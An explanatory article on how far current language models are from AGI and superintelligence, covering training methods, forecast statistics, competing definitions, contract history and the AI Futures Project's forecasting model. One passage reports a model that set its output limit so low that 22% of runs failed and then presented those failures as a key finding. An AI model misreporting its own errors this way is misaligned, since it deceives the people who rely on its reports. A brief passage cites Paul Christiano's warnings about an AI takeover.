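# How far today's language models are from general and superintelligent AI

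## Today's language models and what a timeline forecast says

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their rapid improvement since 2022 has raised the question of how far they are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and from superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and some researchers reject the question as badly posed. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but some of it arises because the forecasts are for different things.

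### How developers make a language model

A neural network is made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an immense quantity of internet text through the network. The network predicts each next fragment of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the correct fragment would have been slightly more probable. Weights that capture some chemistry predict chemistry papers better than weights that don't, so training tends to find them, even though nobody writes rules of chemistry or grammar into the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

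The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers make the model usable through post-training. They first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. One version bases its rewards on human ratings. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the computer grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Because no person has to read the attempts, developers can run this at great scale. However, the method needs a grader that is reliable and inexpensive to run. Such graders exist for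 proofs and code, but not for tasks like judging whether a research plan is worth a year's work.

Developers have also learned to use more computation when a model answers a question. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and added a confident, wrong explanation. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation.

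The last ingredient is scaffolding, the developers' term for ordinary software around the model. The model outputs an instruction, such as to open a file or search the web. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then outputs another instruction. An agent is a model running in this loop towards a goal that a user has set.

### From the chatbots of 2022 to the agents of 2026

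When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the best systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams, write working software from a simple prompt, or match specialists on PhD-level science questions. Three years later the best systems could do all three, and in 2025 reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years published that April, predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice, with coding agents some way ahead of the rest. This was roughly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with little oversight, but that simple errors still derailed longer projects.

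The agents of late 2026 are much steadier. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a system that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. It can ask the user a question and keep working on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job overflowed the window, earlier software compressed everything into a summary and lost details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes as it works, and the older text stays searchable.

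The strongest public models can now do original technical work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest model with solving two open problems in black hole physics, designing three working electronic devices from scratch and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and adds that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or invented facts. Those gaps still matter in ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models regular tasks from their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standard for human staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and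 the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or discarded. In one pilot experiment, a model set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer versions and found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the testing organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

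### What a timeline is

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by one date, a 50% chance by a later date, and some chance of never arriving, rather than predict that it will come in 2031. A headline has room for only one of these numbers, and which one it reports matters a great deal.

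A timeline forecast can be summarized by its mode or its median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines the mode as the year a milestone is most likely to arrive and the median as the time by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two would coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines usually have a long tail on the late side because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today and could be delayed by decades.

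Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 48% thinly over all later years and "never". The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 21%, and the running total does not pass 50% until 2030. "Most likely in 2027" and "probably not before 2030" are therefore both correct descriptions of this forecast.

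When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. They use a demanding definition of AGI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median. A few weeks later, several newspapers, including the Guardian, still compared the old most likely year with the output of the group's newer forecasting model and reported a postponement. The newspapers' figure came from running the model once with every input at its middle value. This can give a noticeably different date from the usual median, which forecasters get by running the model many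 times with different draws for its uncertain inputs and taking the median of the results.

Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, a real postponement of roughly two and a half to three and a half years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Confusion between median and mode is hard to avoid in a scenario, which has to give each event a date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors had tried to show what they thought most likely on the main points, but he accepted that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode for dates.

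After that postponement, Kokotajlo had by April 2026 moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

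That last forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such conditions are easily lost in retelling, and they change the probability. If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule that date out, their overall probability is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The condition matters here because the same post urges AI companies to pause or pace their work.

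### An example: the expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

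The even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the forecast gives a probability of 80%, though the heading above the result could suggest that no such assumption was made. Without that assumption, the probability of arrival by any given year this century must be multiplied by 0.8, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 40%.

| Arrival by | If AGI comes before 2100 (F) | Without that assumption (0.8 × F) |
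|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The even-odds date is therefore the year in which 0.8 × F = 0.5, which gives F = 0.625. That value is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, so linear interpolation puts the date at about 2057. By the same method, the 25% date moves less, from 2039 to about 2042. There is no 90% date this century.

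The 2057 figure is approximate. A straight line assumes that every year from 2050 to 2065 is equally likely, and if the probability declines over that period, the true crossing comes a little sooner. A bigger problem is that the inputs are medians of separate answers. The expert with the median answer on whether AGI will come may not have the median answer on when, and anyone who put the chance of AGI before 2100 below 50% has no even-odds date this century. A careful calculation would convert each person's full curve before combining the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reworks a 2023 survey of AI researchers, also plots the band containing the middle half of the individual curves to show how much the respondents disagree.

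### Four views of the remaining distance

No group that forecasts AGI is an obvious authority. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five such groups. Company leaders know the most about unreleased systems but have an incentive to hype them. Published AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, and people with good forecasting records earned them on near-term political and economic events. The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many disagree.

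Lifland and colleagues are among those who expect superintelligence within a few years, largely because they think AI will soon do the research that improves AI. Others have moved toward this view. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions to METR's recent findings, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though it also lists many sceptics. The panel's median expert, however, thinks general AI will probably come this century but is decades away.

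Some critics think that pretraining, reinforcement learning and agent software will not lead to general AI without a new idea, however much computing power companies add. Their view does not imply a particular date, because nobody can predict when someone will have that idea.

Others think it is more important to watch how quickly AI spreads through the economy than when it is invented. They expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Electricity, for example, took decades to spread after the key inventions. This view is compatible with any of the others. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may still expect most hospitals and law courts to run much as they do now in 2035.

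## What "general" and "superintelligent" AI mean, and how the definition changes the date

People who hold these views disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Some definitions compare an AI system with one person, and others compare it with a whole workforce, which is a far higher standard. Nobody is a better lawyer, accountant, programmer and translator than 90% of the professionals in each field, so every human would fail a test of that kind. An AI system could be as versatile as any individual and still fall well short of the workforce standard.

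### The working definitions

OpenAI defined AGI in the charter it published in April 2018. The text has not changed since at least March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) by the software developer Simon Willison. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a graded scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, adapted the tests psychologists give to people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and described "powerful AI" instead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). For superintelligence, most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forecasters have added the expert panel's definition and the AI Futures Project's ladder of milestones, which begins with the automated coder.

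| Definition | Whom AI has to match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" level | The median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognition, with no gaps |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | The 90th-percentile professional | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5x human cost |
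| Amodei's "powerful AI" | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company's software engineers | Coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A team of the world's best AI researchers | AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | All humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest |

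The charter's full phrase is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. The charter also doesn't say whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, progress in robotics could determine when AI meets the definition.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates how well a system performs (depth) separately from how many kinds of task it covers (breadth). A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "competent" if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. Anyone who uses this scale to predict a date has to say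 which level they mean.

The expert panel's test resembles the "expert" level but is stricter, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A single exception, such as psychotherapy, could delay AGI by years after AI had overtaken people in all the others. The test compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. A note at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives a different version, in which a commercial system has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version is harder to meet because the top performer is better than the 90th percentile, but easier in that AI could fail in a few whole occupations and still qualify.

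The first two milestones on the AI Futures ladder describe a company's choice between its AI and its human staff. That choice would show whether the humans still add more than the AI does, which is what matters. But no company is likely to face it, so forecasters need a proxy they can observe. AI Futures first used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

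Definitions get looser at higher levels of capability. Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI in one place as able to automate all white-collar work, and in another as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Most white-collar work doesn't need a top expert, so AI could take over nearly all of it while the best mathematicians and litigators still outperformed it. The forecast of a 35–65% chance before 2028 might well depend on which description is used.

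Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes speed and quantity as well as ability. Such a system would use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run in millions of copies, each working at least ten times as fast as a human. Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and allows that the advantage might come from speed or numbers. By that standard, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could count as superintelligent even if no single copy had an idea that a Nobel laureate couldn't have. The time between AGI and superintelligence might then be short, since a company that has trained one expert-level system can run as many copies as its chips allow.

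### Scoring a model as a psychologist would score a person

Hendrycks and colleagues turned their definition into a score. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. People who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use such patterns to work out which abilities are distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and weighted each at 10%. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%, which they define as AGI.

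| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

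OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later or learning a user's preference and applying it unprompted. The total score rose by 30 points in about two years, but the score for storing memories didn't rise, and no model can get past 90% until it does. A straight-line projection, which would put the remaining 43 points about three years away, is therefore a poor guide.

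As the previous section described, agents such as GPT-6 Astra now keep searchable notes, but it is debatable whether these count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test underlying abilities, and were wary of general tasks that a system might solve "through compensatory strategies". They would probably not give an agent full marks for memory because it keeps good notes, although an employer might not care whether it remembers something or looks it up.

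The score also leaves out much that matters for jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, points out that the definition behind the score excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A model could in principle score 100% and still be unable to run a project for a month. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict automation.

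### Two questions, 69 years apart

A survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the clearest evidence that the wording of the question changes the dates researchers forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

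The combined forecast gave the first milestone an even chance by 2047. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the second an even chance by 2116, based on 774 responses.

Logically, the second date should not be later than the first, but the researchers' answers put it 69 years later. As 80,000 Hours notes, an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Fitting the tasks together, deciding which comes first and noticing when something has gone wrong are also tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too.

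The same problem appears on a smaller scale. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though an AI that could do every task could also do that job.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep even after AI had become better at every task. But the definition concerns machines that "could be built", whether or not anyone would want to use them. Its other explanation, that respondents didn't think very carefully, seems more likely. They may have read "task" and thought of something like a test question, on which AI had been improving quickly, but read "occupation" and thought of a surgeon or a head teacher with a whole working life of responsibilities. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz wonders whether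 respondents really expect the world to acquire AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. He notes that the result also confused the researchers who ran the survey.

Statistical choices also affect the exact figures. Respondents gave a few pairs of years and probabilities, and AI Impacts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. A date as distant as 2116 depends a good deal on the shape of the curve. The gap between the two forecasts was even wider in the 2022 edition, at 104 years, with a 50% chance by 2060 for one and by 2164 for the other. Within a year, the first forecast became 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

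These forecasts are now three years old, and AI has already met some of them early. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2025, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The wording effect is also a reason to be cautious about any such survey, however recent. Depending on the wording, this one could fairly be reported as showing that AI researchers expect AGI by 2047 or by 2116.

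Forecasters who use the same definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robots. 80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and too lenient, because AI could meet it without being able to do long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. Two groups of forecasters with good track records have used it. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a group called Samotsvety, which had followed AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The first group answered before ChatGPT came out, which explains some of the difference. By February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

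### The claim that AGI is already here

Some academics think general AI already exists. Writing in *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued that today's language models have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they consider three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, much as people judge one another, rather than relying on one decisive test. The first tier, at about the level of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judge that leading models had already reached both. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever achieve, so they don't think it can be necessary for general intelligence.

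This argument is stronger than it may first appear. People with severe amnesia cannot store new memories, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, and nobody expects one person to be competent in every profession. If a stranger could discuss law, fix a program, translate a poem and solve olympiad problems, people would think them unusually intelligent and forgive some odd mistakes. Critics who hold machines to a higher standard than any human need to explain why.

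One reply appeared in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* objects that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which measure specific capabilities under controlled conditions. It argues that success on benchmarks doesn't entail the generality that was central to the original idea of AGI, and that treating the two as the same confuses "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself".

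The last phrase is hard to turn into a test, because a good enough approximation would behave just like the real thing. The point about generality is stronger. People who win olympiad medals usually have other abilities too, such as learning a new job within weeks or noticing that an experiment has failed, but language models that do as well on olympiad problems don't reliably have them. When Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's work this year, the models made mistakes that a far less gifted employee would have avoided. A test result is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

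Chen and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that such a mind is general, though in a different way from a human mind. The disagreement is then mostly about the word "general" and does not affect whether or when AI can replace an accountant.

For that reason, some writers would drop the term. Amodei finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI's effects will not suddenly change when it crosses a capability threshold, so companies and governments gain little from asking when it will. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the term has become "a constantly moving goalpost", but they define it more precisely instead of dropping it.

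Forecasters would lose little by dropping the term "AGI". They can predict when an automated coder, or AI that meets the panel's 90th-percentile test, will arrive without calling either one AGI. But investors, workers and governments would still need to know when AI will be able to do most of what people do.

### AGI as a contract term

For years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft from 2019, and under their agreements Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle such a dispute.

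Willison recounts two ways the companies tried to make it more concrete. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under its terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check that figure, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from chatbots of modest ability, or build a system better than any human expert and earn much less because competitors forced prices down.

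In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would also continue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

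The companies reaffirmed the definition and the process in February 2026, but on April 27 they announced new terms that replaced the milestone, which they had struggled to define for almost seven years, with fixed dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026) explicitly reports that it was removed.

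### Four definitions applied to one model

Whether Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is AGI depends on the test.

Fable 5.2 meets the definition that Chen and colleagues propose. They judged that earlier models had reached the first two tiers, and Fable 5.2 is more capable than those models. Its results in black hole physics may also qualify it for part of the third tier, though physicists would have to decide whether those results count as revolutionary.

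Fable 5.2 probably fails the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people. A model that only operates computers is at a great disadvantage if physical work counts, though the result is closer if only computer work does. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and newer models have presumably improved on that. But the study included only tasks that language models could attempt, and it counted minimally sufficient work as a success, which is a lower standard than the charter's. Ethan Mollick's verdict of "almost" also puts Fable 5.2 just short of the charter's standard. His view and Epoch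 AI's tests are limited evidence about the whole economy, so the failure is not certain.

The expert panel's definition is easier to apply, because falling short in one occupation is enough to rule a model out. Fable 5.2 failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. That standard is not a percentile, but a model that does worse work than an employer expects of ordinary staff is not outperforming the 90th-percentile professional. Fable 5.2 therefore does not meet the panel's definition, whatever it costs to run.

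Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Claude is an automated coder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. It concludes that leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research work entirely to AI, including most research code and the filtering of training data. These figures measure how much work the AI does, but the definition depends on what the company would lose without its engineers. Anthropic might still keep its engineers over Claude if they write only a tenth of the code but provide most of the judgement about what to build and which errors matter, though it might not if they mainly approve what Claude has written.

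## The view that superintelligence will arrive within a few years

People who expect superintelligence within a few years think AI will first take over AI companies' own work, starting with coding and then the rest of AI research. The automated researchers would then build systems that can do all other cognitive work, so the companies wouldn't have to automate law, medicine and engineering one at a time. If this is right, how close AI is to doing AI research matters more for the date than how clumsy it is at ordinary office tasks.

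### From coding to all cognitive work

An AI company improves its models by thinking of a change, writing code to try it, running the experiment and deciding what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how AI has taken on more of this work at the company over several years. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit entire files. By mid-2026 the agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents, and the average engineer shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In the last stage, agents would build and train new models themselves. Anthropic dates that stage "20XX" and calls it "not inevitable", but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

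Besides coding, research requires what the AI Futures Project calls "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. People who hold this view expect a workforce of AI copies, each with the taste of the best human researcher, to make many years of progress in one year, though the speedup depends on how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the work down.

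The step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else has the least support. Proponents reason that automated researchers would find ways to supply whatever the models still lacked. Kokotajlo, for example, is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because researchers have overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He does take two seriously: models don't keep learning after training, and they need far more data than people do. Both are research problems, so a superhuman AI researcher might solve them. But the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast its dates, converts skill at AI research into general ability in a way that its developers call "very rough".

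*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story with dates. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with 200 times the computation of GPT-4 and is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. AI then goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, threw away the first complete version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in a July addition to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress has been about 75% as fast as in the story.

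### Who expects it, and when

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecast. Its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On 10 November 2026, they also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, again assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

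Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. His definition is close to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI and sets a lower standard than Bostrom's, so his date and the group's are easier to compare than their different terms would imply.

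Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, talks about the risk of an AI takeover. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Christiano's November interview with Patel, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Forbes Australia, reporting on his Hinton Lectures the same month, quotes him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". These statements give no median date for superintelligence, but a takeover requires AI capable of one, so he must think it quite possible that such systems will exist by then.

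The heads of the leading AI companies are less precise. Anthropic at one point predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, restates it in a form that could be proved wrong, and explains why it probably will be. Dario Amodei's later statements are less specific about timing. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* describes him in February 2026 as expecting a "country of geniuses" in "just a few years". In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That would be mid-2027 to mid-2028. In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower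 Jacob Coxon agree* that both men thought something terrifying could happen within months, but this warning doesn't give a date for any milestone.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told Patel in February that he was confident the technical milestone could be reached soon but less certain when the revenue would follow. Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than its larger competitors because a slight miscalculation about spending could ruin the company.

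In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had, like Amodei, predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. More than three of those years remain, and events since then have not discredited the prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

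### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Model simulates progress in three stages. In the first, AI gets better at coding until it becomes an automated coder. In the second, its research taste improves until it is as good as the best human researcher's, which makes the AI a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others its self-improvement stalls until more chips are available.

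The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, but no one has observed one yet. They therefore extrapolate from a quantity they can observe today to estimate its value when the automated coder arrives. In August 2026 they used three such quantities as anchors.

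The oldest is the time horizon, which is the length of coding task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its main advantage is that METR measures it. However, as the previous section described, nobody knows which length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend should curve upwards, and that choice alone can greatly change the predicted date.

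Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It is much harder to measure than a time horizon, but forecasters have a better idea of how much uplift an automated coder would produce than of what time horizon it would have. The full model assumes that AI can do a growing share of coding tasks as it becomes more capable. Today's uplift and its growth rate determine how that share grows in the model, and forecasters can then find when AI does every coding task.

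The last anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend that relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue also depends on factors that have little to do with AI ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected this to slow and put their median for the current rate at five to seven times a year.

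Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, and the model mixes the resulting dates using those weights. Uplift got the most weight. The three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the methods share one model of how computing power and algorithms will improve. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their values before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified uplift model when he set his uplift values.

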